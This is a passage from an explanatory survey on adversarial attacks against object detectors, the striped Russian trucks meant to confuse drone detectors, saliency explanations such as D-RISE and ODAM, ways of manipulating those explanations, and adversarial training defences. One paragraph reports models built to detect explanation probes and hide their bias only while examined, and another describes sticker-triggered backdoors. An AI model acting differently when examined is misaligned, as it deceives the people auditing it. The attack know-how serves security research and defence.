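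Winter and colleagues therefore added two measures. The first is average precision with all classes merged into one, which shows whether the detector still finds objects regardless of their labels. The second is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. Against YOLOv3, EBAD lowered the merged-class precision by 20% and the share of objects found and correctly labeled by 51%, as expected from an attack on labels. PhantomSponges lowered them by only 10% and 11%, because its designers wanted to add boxes while preserving the existing ones.

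The second measure is closer to what a security operator needs. By this measure, YOLOv3 found and correctly labelled 85.8% of objects in clean images. OSFD reduced that share by 70%, to about 26%.

Neither study tested a detector trained to find weapons. Winter and colleagues also left out attacks designed to hide objects, the most obvious threat to a security system, because no recent one had public code. They excluded patches because a common visibility score would not suit them, and physical attacks because nobody can reproduce them consistently.

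### Attacks on models the attacker has not seen

An outsider rarely has the weights of a commercial detector, so an attack's success depends largely on how well it transfers from a substitute model, called a surrogate. Early attacks often transferred badly. Winter and colleagues cut the AP50 of one YOLOv3 implementation from 78.7% to 1.9% with TOG. When they applied it to another implementation of the same design, AP50 fell only from 75.8% to 59.5%.

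Some attacks lose much of their effect under ordinary image processing. AFOG, a recent attack built directly on DETR, reduced that detector's AP50 to 13.2%. After Winter and colleagues resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, AP50 rose to 66.6%, compared with 80.3% on clean images. An attacker who does not know how a system resizes its images could therefore lose most of the attack's effect.

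Newer attacks transfer better. The table shows Winter and colleagues' results for seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on VOC2007, a second standard collection. OSFD, which distorts the features a network extracts rather than its final scores, appears three times because the researchers built it on three different surrogates.

| Detector | AP50 on clean images (%) | Drop from OSFD built on YOLOv3 (%) | Drop from OSFD built on Faster R-CNN (%) | Drop from OSFD built on Mask R-CNN (%) | Drop from PhantomSponges (%) |
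|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO | 89.6 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to detectors based on transformers, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another, but their table only partly supports this. DETR uses a transformer to predict its boxes, and the tested version of Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone, yet every version of OSFD reduced the AP50 of both by more than three-quarters. Only DINO held up against OSFD. The results for EBAD and CAA fit the conclusion better, since neither attack reduced Mask R-CNN's AP50 by more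 than about 17%.

DINO's resistance may also depend on the choice of surrogate. It lost the most, 40.2%, to the version of OSFD built on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is from the Swin family, like DINO's. Winter and colleagues built no attack on DINO itself, so their results do not show how well it would resist an attacker who had its weights.

A detector's resistance to attacks transferred from other models does not reliably predict its resistance to attacks built on itself. Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to build attacks on each of seven detectors and test them on all seven. A small version of YOLOv3 lost 43% of its average precision to the attack built on itself, the largest drop of the seven, but an average of only 4% to attacks built on the others, the smallest. A shared backbone did not reliably help the attacker either. Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, FCOS and DETR all used the same backbone,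 but attacks built on Faster R-CNN caused a drop of 19% in RetinaNet and only about 7% in FCOS and DETR.

An attacker can improve transfer by using several surrogates at once. EBAD reduced DETR's average precision by 17% with two surrogates and by 25% with four. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues also tested random noise of the same maximum size, which reduced DETR's average precision by 6%. For the larger version of Grounding DINO, a newer detector trained on images paired with text, the reductions were 4% with two surrogates, 6% with four and 2% with noise. Much of the apparent effect on that detector could have come from any slight degradation of the image.

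Accuracy on small objects fell by more than these averages. Under the four-surrogate attack, a version of Faster R-CNN that the attacker had not used lost 33% of its average precision on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 21% on objects larger than 96 by 96. Grounding DINO lost 14% on the small objects and 3% on the large ones. Vehicles in aerial images and distant people in surveillance footage are often smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

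Transferring an attack to a real security system could be harder than in either study. The surrogates and targets were all trained on the same public photographs, whereas a vendor of gun detectors trains on its own unpublished images. But if the vendor fine-tunes a public model, the resulting detector may keep some of that model's weaknesses.

### The striped trucks of 2026

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks painted with bold white patterns began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks in two designs, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covers most outer surfaces, including the wheels. At the time, Ukraine was using drones such as the American-made Hornet to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the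 front. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a Hornet operator reportedly selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then flies to it by itself.

The experts journalists consulted mostly agree on the purpose of the paint. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training images would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the model learned from. Both men were reasoning from how detectors learn, and neither reported a test on a drone.

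Others doubt that the paint achieves much. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which reproduces a France 24 report, quotes a Russian blogger who thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms. In the same report, Branka Marijan of the Canadian research institute Project Ploughshares pointed out that thermal cameras respond to engine heat. Stripes offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on such a camera.

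*Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry?*, on the Czech site Aktuálně.cz, quotes the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express as expecting the paint to have minimal effect on an operator who has a truck in view. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian military-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. But one person may oversee several drones at once, and Newdick suspects that the paint is meant for the search phase, when software scans for targets. If nobody is watching the feed then, the search amounts to alarm-only review, in which a person sees only what the software flags.

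Any benefit may not last. Humphreys expects that Ukraine could retrain its models on thousands of images of striped trucks, and that Russia could then change the pattern and restart the cycle. But Marijan warns that a model tuned too closely to one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. The paint could also make the trucks easier to find. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like it, so Newdick suggests that a drone could be trained to look for the stripes.

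The stripes on the trucks have not been shown to be an adversarial attack of the kind measured above. Infobae, in its Spanish version of an article from *The Economist*, mentions the trucks alongside a plastic turtle from 2017 whose shell pattern led a computer to classify it as a rifle. The turtle's makers designed that pattern to exploit a model. None of the published reports describes anyone doing the same with the stripes, which the trucks' crews could have applied without testing them on a detector.

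An attacker creates an optimised attack by searching for a pattern that makes a model fail in a chosen way. An unfamiliar appearance, such as a striped truck, falls outside what a detector has learned, and the detector may fail in any way or not at all. Adding pictures of striped trucks to the training data could fix the detector's problem with those stripes, but an attacker who optimises patterns can repeat the search on the retrained model.

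Foliage and netting also make vehicles look unfamiliar without any optimisation. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of camouflaged military vehicles, mostly photographed close up and from the ground. The vehicles were generally clearly visible, and telling similar types apart was harder than finding them. Stripes might likewise leave a detector able to find a truck but not to identify its type. A drone searching only for military trucks could then ignore it, although detectors may make different errors when viewing vehicles from the air.

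Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the paint's effect on Ukrainian drones. There are also no figures for the nearest precedent, the tyres that Russia put on the wings of parked bombers, though Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models had difficulty recognising such a plane. To measure the paint's effect, researchers would have to compare how often the same detector missed painted and plain trucks from similar distances. To show that the particular pattern mattered, they would also have to test trucks with arbitrary markings of similar contrast, for the same reason that Nguyen and colleagues included random noise.

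## How a detection is explained, and how the explanation can be manipulated

Post-hoc explanations of detections are usually saliency maps. Researchers compute these maps mainly by hiding parts of the image and recording how the detection changes, or by following gradients back through the network. They have tried both methods on object detectors, checked whether the maps depend on the model, and asked people which maps they prefer. Most attacks on explanations, and most defences against those attacks, come from work on image classifiers.

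### D-RISE step by step

To explain a classifier's output, a researcher can hide part of the image and see how far the probability of "pistol" falls. Detectors make this harder because they produce many candidate boxes, and hiding part of the image can move, relabel or remove any of them. Petsiuk and colleagues solved the problem by measuring how closely the detector can still reproduce one chosen detection. Their method, D-RISE, has five steps:

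1. Choose the detection to explain, with its box and label. This is the target.
2. Generate random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, in which every cell has a 50% chance of staying visible. D-RISE enlarges the grid to cover the image, softens the edges of the cells and shifts the grid by a random amount.
3. Apply each mask to the image and run the detector on the result.
4. Compare all the candidate boxes with the target and keep the highest similarity score.
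5. Multiply each mask by its score and add up the results.

The similarity between the target and a candidate box is a product:

*s* = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the intersection over union (IoU). Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have no class in common. One low factor makes the whole score low. The score omits the third factor for Faster R-CNN, which has no objectness score.

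Suppose a camera frame has four regions, showing a pistol's barrel, its grip, a sleeve and a wall, and D-RISE uses only three masks. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Mask | Visible regions | Box overlap | Class similarity | Objectness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Barrel, grip | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Barrel, wall | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Grip, sleeve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

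The barrel is visible under the first two masks, so its total is 0.77 + 0.24 = 1.01. The grip gets 0.77 + 0.10 = 0.87, the wall 0.24 and the sleeve 0.10. The heat map is therefore hottest over the barrel and almost as hot over the grip. Dividing every total by three would give averages without changing the pattern.

Three masks are far too few for a reliable map. The wall scores higher than the sleeve only because it happened to be visible together with the barrel. Over thousands of masks, such coincidences even out. A region that makes no difference to the detection is visible about half the time, so it gets about half of the total score, while a region that the detector needs gets more. Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks, which took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card. That is too slow for an operator deciding on a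 gun alarm but acceptable for an engineer investigating a false alarm.

To test whether D-RISE identifies the real cause of an error, Petsiuk and colleagues built a flaw into a detector by training YOLOv3 on photographs with a dot at one corner of the box around every fire hydrant. When they moved the dot in test images, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only background, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot. This is good evidence of faithfulness because the researchers knew what the detector had learned, although a solid dot is easier to locate than a faint texture. In ordinary testing, on images without dots, the flaw showed up only as a drop of about 11% in average precision for hydrants.

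Heat outside the bounding box does not always indicate a flaw. D-RISE showed that detectors find sinks partly by the taps above them, which annotators had left outside the boxes in the training images.

Masking also creates images unlike any in the detector's training data. In a baggage X-ray, where dense metal looks dark, a blacked-out patch may resemble an object, so results from everyday photographs may not hold for X-ray images.

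### Gradients instead of masks

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, avoid the thousands of repeated runs by using gradients. Their method starts from a single number in the detector's output, such as the handgun score of one box, which they call *Y*. It takes the feature maps *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on from a layer inside the network, and computes how much *Y* would respond to a small change at each position of each map. It then smooths these gradients locally, multiplies them by the feature values and adds up the results:

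*H* = ReLU( Σₖ Φ(∂*Y*/∂*A*ₖ) ∘ *A*ₖ )

Here Φ is the smoothing, ∘ multiplies position by position, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. If a feature has the value 2 and a smoothed gradient of 0.3 at some position, it adds 0.6 to the heat map there.

Grad-CAM, an older method for classifiers, averages each gradient map into one number, which discards the position information. When Zhao and Chan applied it to a detector, it highlighted everybody in the picture even when they wanted to explain the detection of one person. Their own method, ODAM, keeps the position information and can highlight one person without the others. It can also explain each edge of the box separately from the label. In their examples, the class score depended mostly on the middle of the object, while the box edges depended mostly on its outer parts.

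With the FCOS detector, ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds to explain each detection. D-RISE takes about three minutes per image, though a single set of runs can explain every detection in the image. For an image with 20 detections, ODAM would take about 0.04 seconds and D-RISE about 180 seconds.

This speed requires access to the inside of the network, which the buyer of a commercial detector may not have. D-RISE does not need that access, but it compares the target with the full list of candidates and their class probabilities, so a product that returns only its final boxes would give it less information.

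Zhao and Chan also compared how faithful the maps are. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the detector's score falls. An insertion test adds them to an empty image and measures how fast the score rises. ODAM and D-RISE were nearly equal on deletion (72.7 and 73.4, where lower is better), but ODAM did better on insertion (50.3 against 43.4).

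The difference was much larger in crowds. In a collection with an average of 23 people per image, the hottest point of ODAM's map lay inside the right person's box 95.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for D-RISE. Zhao and Chan attribute this to the collection's single object class, which means that D-RISE's class similarity is always 1 and cannot help to tell candidates apart. A gun detector whose only class is "gun" would lose the same information, although box overlap may be enough when a single gun is in view. These comparisons come from ODAM's developers, who used D-RISE with its published settings rather than settings chosen for crowds.

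### Explaining an object the detector missed

When a detector misses a pistol, there is no detection to explain. D-RISE can still produce a saliency map if someone draws a box around the pistol and labels it. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed. The map highlighted the straps, so the network had responded to them even though no backpack appeared in the final output. They suggest that the fault then probably lies in a later stage, such as non-maximum suppression. A map with no relevant region would suggest that the network never learned to recognise the object.

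Gradient methods can sometimes explain missed objects, although Petsiuk and colleagues say they cannot because they have no starting point. In *DExT*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022) computed gradient maps for a partly trained detector that did not yet report anything, starting from the output position at which the fully trained version later found the object. Like Petsiuk and colleagues, they had to know where to look.

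The technique therefore suits engineers who test a detector with weapons in known positions, not operators during a hiding attack.

### Whether the maps depend on the detector

A method that merely traces edges could produce a heat map that covers the pistol. The two tests described earlier, one with random weights and one with random training labels, check for this. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced them and applied them to classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) extended them to detectors.

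One study combined four gradient-based explanation methods with three detectors: Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. It randomised the detectors' weights in stages and compared the explanation maps for 15 photographs by eye and with a similarity measure. A combination lost points if the map from the fully randomised detector still traced edges or picked out only the object, and gained points if the map's texture or range of values changed. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with each of the four methods, and SSD scored 5 with each. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two methods but only 1 with the other two, which produced a checkerboard pattern that persisted even when all the weights were random.

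Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the method, but their scores for Faster R-CNN show that the method can also matter a great deal. The paper's results section reports that all the methods pass the test with random weights, but its conclusion says that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The test with random labels, however, used only SSD, on sonar images of marine debris. It is safest for a buyer to ask for the test on the exact combination of detector and explanation method on offer.

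Colour can hide a failed explanation. Software usually rescales each map so that its highest value appears red, however small that value is. In the examples Padmanabhan and colleagues show from the random-label test, the peak values of the two detectors' maps differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, which an operator could not tell from the colours alone.

The study did not include D-RISE, which only its developers have checked, and only briefly. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) proposes a newer method, VX-CODE, and illustrates the random-weight test with an example on DETR.

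*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some of the original failures may have come from the images and tasks rather than from the explanation methods. If a picture shows one object against a plain background, for instance, nearly all the detail is in the object, so maps from a trained and a random model may look alike. Some methods that had failed the original tests passed on tasks that Yona and Greenfeld designed to avoid this problem. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate a method further, but it doesn't prove that the method ignores the model.

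### What people's preferences show

Petsiuk and colleagues also tested whether D-RISE's maps help people recognise the better of two detectors. They chose 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and a smaller version, YOLOv3-Tiny, had detected correctly, so the detections themselves did not show which was better. On COCO, the larger detector has a mean average precision of 55.3% and the smaller one 33.1%. Thirty-two people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk took part, giving five judgements per object in total. They favoured the better detector's explanation in 50.2% of the comparisons and the worse detector's in 27.4%.

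Zhao and Chan ran a similar study with ODAM, using two versions of FCOS that were closer in quality, with mean average precisions of 42.3% and 36.6%. The better version's explanations won by 38.2% to 28.6%.

The maps evidently carry some information about a detector's quality. But every detection in these studies was correct, so the results do not show that the maps help people recognise a false alarm, let alone an attack. The participants also judged everyday objects that they could see for themselves. Separate experiments are needed to test whether explanations improve security operators' decisions.

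People's preference for an explanation also doesn't prove that it is faithful. For the detector trained on dotted hydrants, a faithful map highlights the dot, but most people would probably find a map that highlights the hydrant more reasonable.

Zhao and Chan acknowledge a trade-off between separating objects clearly in heat maps and keeping the maps faithful to the detector, since a map confined to one object leaves out any context that the detector used. In one experiment, they trained FCOS further to produce separate heat maps for neighbouring objects. Participants became slightly more accurate at identifying which person in a crowd a map referred to, from 94.0% to 94.7%, and their average confidence rose from 4.6 to 4.8. However, the score on the insertion test, which measures faithfulness, fell from 50.3 to 46.7.

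### Two ways to manipulate an explanation

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for an image *x*, and *g*(*f*, *x*) the explanation of that output. An attacker replaces *x* with a slightly different image *x*′. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, the attacker can change the explanation and preserve the output:

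*f*(*x*′) ≈ *f*(*x*), but *g*(*f*, *x*′) ≠ *g*(*f*, *x*)

Alternatively, the attacker can change the output and preserve the explanation, so that a wrong result comes with an ordinary-looking heat map:

*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), but *g*(*f*, *x*′) ≈ *g*(*f*, *x*)

An explanation can change even when the output barely does, because many explanations measure the output's slope, which can change abruptly. In the function *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*), the second term never alters the output by more than 0.01, but it makes the slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000*x*), swing between −9 and 11. Moving *x* by about 0.003 can turn a slope of 11 into one of −9, and an explanation based on the slope would then count the same pixel against the label instead of for it.

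Neural networks have similar ripples in millions of directions. In the earliest attack that Baniecki and Biecek record, the attacker repeatedly computes and applies the small change to each pixel that would alter the explanation most. The attack must keep the total change within the perturbation budget ε and leave the predicted class unchanged.

For a detector, both definitions must apply to a single detection. The output counts as unchanged if the attacked image still produces a box in roughly the same place, with the same label and a score above the threshold. The second manipulation applies when the detector mislabels an object or reports one that isn't there. It serves no purpose in an attack that hides an object, because the operator sees neither a box nor a heat map.

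Manipulated explanations are therefore dangerous mainly for alarms that reach the operator. If misleading heat maps halved the share of alarms that the operator confirmed, the share of threats stopped under alarm-only review would fall from the 0.81 calculated earlier to about 0.41, even if the detector made no more mistakes. Such an effect is more plausible for a block of possible explosive than for a pistol in plain view.

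Some attackers can alter the model as well as the image. Baniecki and Biecek describe a backdoored classifier that normally produces ordinary heat maps. When a particular sticker appears in the picture, the classifier still recognises an otter but produces a completely different map. Their example of the second manipulation, which they call "full disguise", is also a backdoor. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) cites earlier work that achieved the same effect by changing only the image. A backdoor is harder to plant because the attacker must interfere with training, but a passenger could then trigger it with a sticker on a suitcase.

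A dishonest supplier could also build a model that behaves well only while someone is examining it. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining decisions based on tables of data, feed the model many altered inputs. Researchers have built models that recognise those inputs and give unbiased answers to them, while staying biased on real cases. D-RISE also relies on altered inputs, and an image with half its area blacked out is easy to recognise, so the same trick could in principle work against it.

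Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists no object detectors in its tables of attacks and defences. Several of the experiments used photographs from detection datasets, but the models the survey lists for them are classifiers.

### Misleading the person as well

The person who sees an explanation also sees the image and the label, so an attacker has to consider all three. Vadillo and colleagues worked out which combinations of these could deceive that person. Their framework is conceptual, includes no experiments, and was written for classifiers. The table applies four of its cases to an X-ray image of a suitcase containing a pistol.

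| Label | Heat map | Likely effect on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: "pistol" | Covers a water bottle beside the pistol | May dismiss a genuine alarm |
| Correct: "pistol" | Covers only a minor part of the pistol | Confirms the alarm but gets a false idea of how the detector works |
| Wrong: "drill" | Covers the handle and trigger, which a drill also has | May accept the wrong label |
| Wrong: "drill" | Covers a phone charger | May notice that something is wrong |

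The third case may take an attacker little effort. A heatmap that highlights a handle is consistent with either "pistol" or "drill". If an attack changes the label but leaves the heatmap on the object, the explanation looks normal without further manipulation.

How much an attacker can manipulate an explanation depends on the reviewer's expertise. According to Vadillo and colleagues, a reviewer with no knowledge of the task may accept any explanation, while one with moderate knowledge expects it to fit the visible features or the label. An expert notices plain errors, so the attacker has to rely on ambiguous images, such as those of a crowded suitcase, and could highlight a second object that really is there.

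Vadillo and colleagues also describe an attack that exploits an error the expert has already made. Suppose a screener mistakes a dismantled gun for tools, but the detector would have flagged it. An attacker who changes the detector's output to match the screener's mistake removes the only warning. The attack applies to full review, where the screener forms an opinion of the whole image.

Evidence that manipulated explanations deceive people comes from text rather than images. In an experiment that Baniecki and Biecek summarise, 140 crowdsourced participants gave 3,500 answers on whether a model had correctly classified film reviews as positive or negative. Manipulated explanations misled many of the participants. Security staff have training that these participants lacked, but they also have less time, and their images are harder to judge than film reviews.

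Explanations can also inform an attacker directly, as Vadillo and colleagues note, by revealing which features a model relies on.

### Averaging several methods

An attack designed for one explanation method often has much less effect on another. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, therefore averaged the maps from three gradient-based methods. Their argument starts from an identity that holds for any set of estimates, with errors and spread measured as squared differences:

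average error of the methods = error of the averaged map + spread of the methods around their average

Suppose the true importance of a pixel is 0.5 and two explanation methods give 0.3 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The averaged map gives 0.6, with a squared error of 0.01, and the other 0.09 is the variance between the two methods. Since variance cannot be negative, the averaged map's squared error is never larger than the average of the methods' squared errors. It can still be larger than that of the best method, and averaging gains nothing if an attacker pushes all the methods to the same wrong answer. The argument also assumes that there is one true explanation.

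Rieger and Hansen tested the idea on an image classifier with 100 photographs. They assumed that the attacker knew the network's weights, the three methods and how they were combined. The attacker tried to make the heat map of one image resemble that of another. The attack raised the correlation between the two maps by 0.74 to 0.82 with single methods, but by 0.54 with the averaged map.

A second attack was designed to make the centre of the image look irrelevant. Averaging makes this attack harder but does not stop it. The averaged map kept 14% of the original importance at the centre, while the single methods kept between 1% and 6%. A map that loses 86% of the importance there would still mislead an operator, although Rieger and Hansen describe the averaged explanation as robust.

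A defender could also keep the explanation method secret or pick one at random, since attacks transfer poorly between methods. This defense fails if the attacker can alter the network. Rieger and Hansen cite such an attack, which affected every explanation method considered in that study. Their own experiments did not include D-RISE or ODAM.

### Smoothing

A developer can instead apply one method to many slightly noisy copies of the image and average the maps. In the rippled-function example, averaging the slope over an interval much wider than the ripples gives a value close to 1, which describes the overall trend.

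A plain average is sensitive to extreme values, so *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) estimates the median importance of each pixel instead. If five noisy copies give a pixel scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the mean is 0.38 but the median is 0.3. Each score has an even chance of exceeding the true median, so the number of scores above it follows the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The paper's method, MeTFA, uses this distribution to calculate a range that should contain the median, then averages only the scores inside that range. It can also mark the pixels whose importance is statistically significant, to show an operator which parts of a map to take seriously.

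Ten noisy copies were enough to cut the variation in classifiers' gradient maps by more than half. Gan and colleagues report that MeTFA also helps against attacks on explanations, including attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

Smoothing made the maps more stable but slightly less faithful for some methods. On a combined measure of insertion and deletion, where higher is better, RISE, the classifier method from which D-RISE developed, fell from 0.40 to 0.37, while another method, IGOS, rose from 0.24 to 0.28. Some loss is unsurprising because a smoothed map describes the model's average behavior around the image. If an attacker has found a small region of inputs where the model gives a wrong answer, the smoothed map may explain the answer the model would give for nearby images instead.

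Gan and colleagues' closest experiment to detection was on segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. The model recognised cyclists partly by their bicycles, and its explanation map correctly highlighted the bicycle. Random noise made the map irrelevant, and MeTFA restored it, but the experiment did not test MeTFA against an attacker.

Smoothing also multiplies the computing time. With fifty noisy copies, ODAM would take about a tenth of a second per detection, while D-RISE would take nearly an hour per image with YOLOv3.

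Another option is to replace the network's activation functions with smoother ones when computing the explanation. Rieger and Hansen object that the explanation then describes a different network from the one that made the decision.

### Certified explanations

A certified explanation comes with a proof that no change within a given set can alter it by more than a given amount. In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek describe such proofs for changes to the image and to the model's weights. The experiments they list used classifiers, some of them small networks for handwritten digits, medical images or tables of personal data. They found no clear defence against backdoors or poisoned training data.

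A certificate proves that an explanation is stable, but not that it is faithful to the detector. A method that returned the same heat map for every image would be certified for any perturbation budget, yet it would fail the test with random weights because the map would not depend on the detector. A useful explanation has to change when the model changes but stay the same when an attacker slightly alters the pixels, so developers need to test for both.

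Stable explanations can help an attacker if the detector's output is less stable. Suppose a certificate guarantees that the heat map an operator sees cannot change noticeably within a budget ε, but an attacker can change the label within the same budget. Every such attack then leaves the heat map looking the same, which is the second manipulation.

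## Training detectors to resist attack, and what it costs

To make the detection itself harder to change, and not just its explanation, developers mostly train the detector on attacked images, which is called adversarial training. They can also limit how strongly the network reacts to changes in its input, vary the network at random, or add a module whose behaviour they can prove. The results below all come from object detectors, but these looked for people, vehicles, road signs, runways and everyday objects rather than weapons, and none used X-ray images.

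### One training step

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search for a damaging perturbation inside the training of the detector:

min over θ of the average, over the training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, θ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of maximizing the loss against the current detector. The outer part is a search for weights θ that keep the loss low even on the attacked images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with one or more gradient steps.

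Given a training photograph of a street with one car, the training program computes how the loss responds to each pixel and shifts every pixel by, say, 8 brightness steps in whichever direction raises the loss. It then runs the detector on the altered photograph and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the box and label for the car are closer to the correct ones. The program has to compute new pixel shifts at the next step, because the old ones were chosen for weights that have since changed. Repeating this computation makes training slow, and the program trains the detector only against the kind of attack it generates.

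### When boxes and labels conflict

A perturbation that raises a detector's class loss may lower its box loss. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) studied this conflict in SSD, a one-stage detector. Attacking only the class loss also made the boxes less accurate, and attacking the box loss also caused wrong labels, because both outputs depend on the same backbone. But the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction.

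Suppose brightening one pixel raises the class loss by 3 and lowers the box loss by 2. An attack that maximizes the sum of the two losses brightens the pixel, which adds only 1 to the total and makes the predicted box more accurate. The detector then trains on an image that hardly tests its box predictions.

Zhang and Wang avoided this by attacking each loss separately:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the training image.
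2. Make one attacked copy that raises the class loss and another that raises the box loss.
3. Run the detector on both copies and keep the one with the higher total loss.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the total loss on that copy.

They compared this multi-task method with simpler kinds of adversarial training on VOC2007, using whole-image perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps. The table gives mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5. The researchers did not use DAG, a published attack on the labels, in training.

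| Loss attacked during training | Clean images (%) | Attack on class loss (%) | Attack on box loss (%) | DAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Class loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| Box loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Each separately (multi-task) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Attacking the sum of the losses, the most direct way to adapt adversarial training from classifiers, gave the lowest clean score. In theory, choosing between two copies of the image can only weaken the attack used in training, since the image with the highest total loss may be neither of them. The better results from this method are therefore consistent with the gradients interfering with each other, but do not prove it.

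The multi-task detector lost a third of its accuracy on clean images, and under attack it still scored far below an ordinary detector on clean images. With the same design on the larger COCO collection, accuracy fell from 39.8% to 27.8% on clean images and rose from 2.8% to 16.5% under another attack, RAP.

### Better starting points

Later researchers tried to reduce this drawback. RobustDet, published in 2022, changed the network's convolution layers to treat clean and attacked images differently, so that learning from one would interfere less with learning from the other. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers must train RobustDet from scratch on a large amount of data.

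Other researchers changed the backbone. Developers usually start with one already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. An adversarially pre-trained backbone has learned to classify attacked photographs, so the detector begins with features that are harder to disturb. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, consider such a backbone necessary for successful adversarial training of a detector. They found none available for current YOLO detectors and left that family out of their tests.

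Part of the accuracy loss in 2019 also came from the training set-up. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) retrained SSD using the multi-task method, with and without batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features during training. The version without it had a clean AP50 of 64.1%, compared with 46.6% for the version with it, and did better against all six attacks they tried. An ordinary SSD scored 78.7%, so adversarial training still reduced clean accuracy, but by much less than results from the original method suggested.

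### PBCAT against patches and patterned clothing

Li and colleagues designed PBCAT, short for patch-based composite adversarial training, for physical attacks with printed patches or patterned clothes.

During training, PBCAT gives each object a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random position in its box. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to infer the box's edges from the patch. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes do the most damage. Pixels in those squares can change by up to 64 of the 255 brightness steps. PBCAT also perturbs the whole image by up to 4 steps.

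PBCAT saves time by computing the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same pass through the network. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD, an earlier method that trains only on whole-image perturbations.

The defended detector was trained on COCO and tested on person detection against three attacks. AdvPatch places a patch on the person, AdvTexture covers the clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like camouflage. The patterns were added digitally and optimised with full access to the defended detector.

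With Faster R-CNN, PBCAT raised AP50 under AdvPatch from 37.3% to 77.6%, while AdvOD reached 56.1%. Under AdvTexture, PBCAT raised AP50 from 0.2% to 60.2%, while AdvOD reached 30.5%. The clean score on the photographs used for AdvPatch fell only from 96.2% to 95.4%.

Training on patches alone did not help. The detector scored 35.4% under AdvPatch, slightly less than with no defence, and under 2% against both clothing patterns. Adding the faint whole-image perturbation raised the AdvPatch score to 72.8%, and choosing squares by their gradients provided the rest of the improvement. Much larger training patches made the detector weaker. Li and colleagues suspect that such patches destroy too much of the object for the network to learn from.

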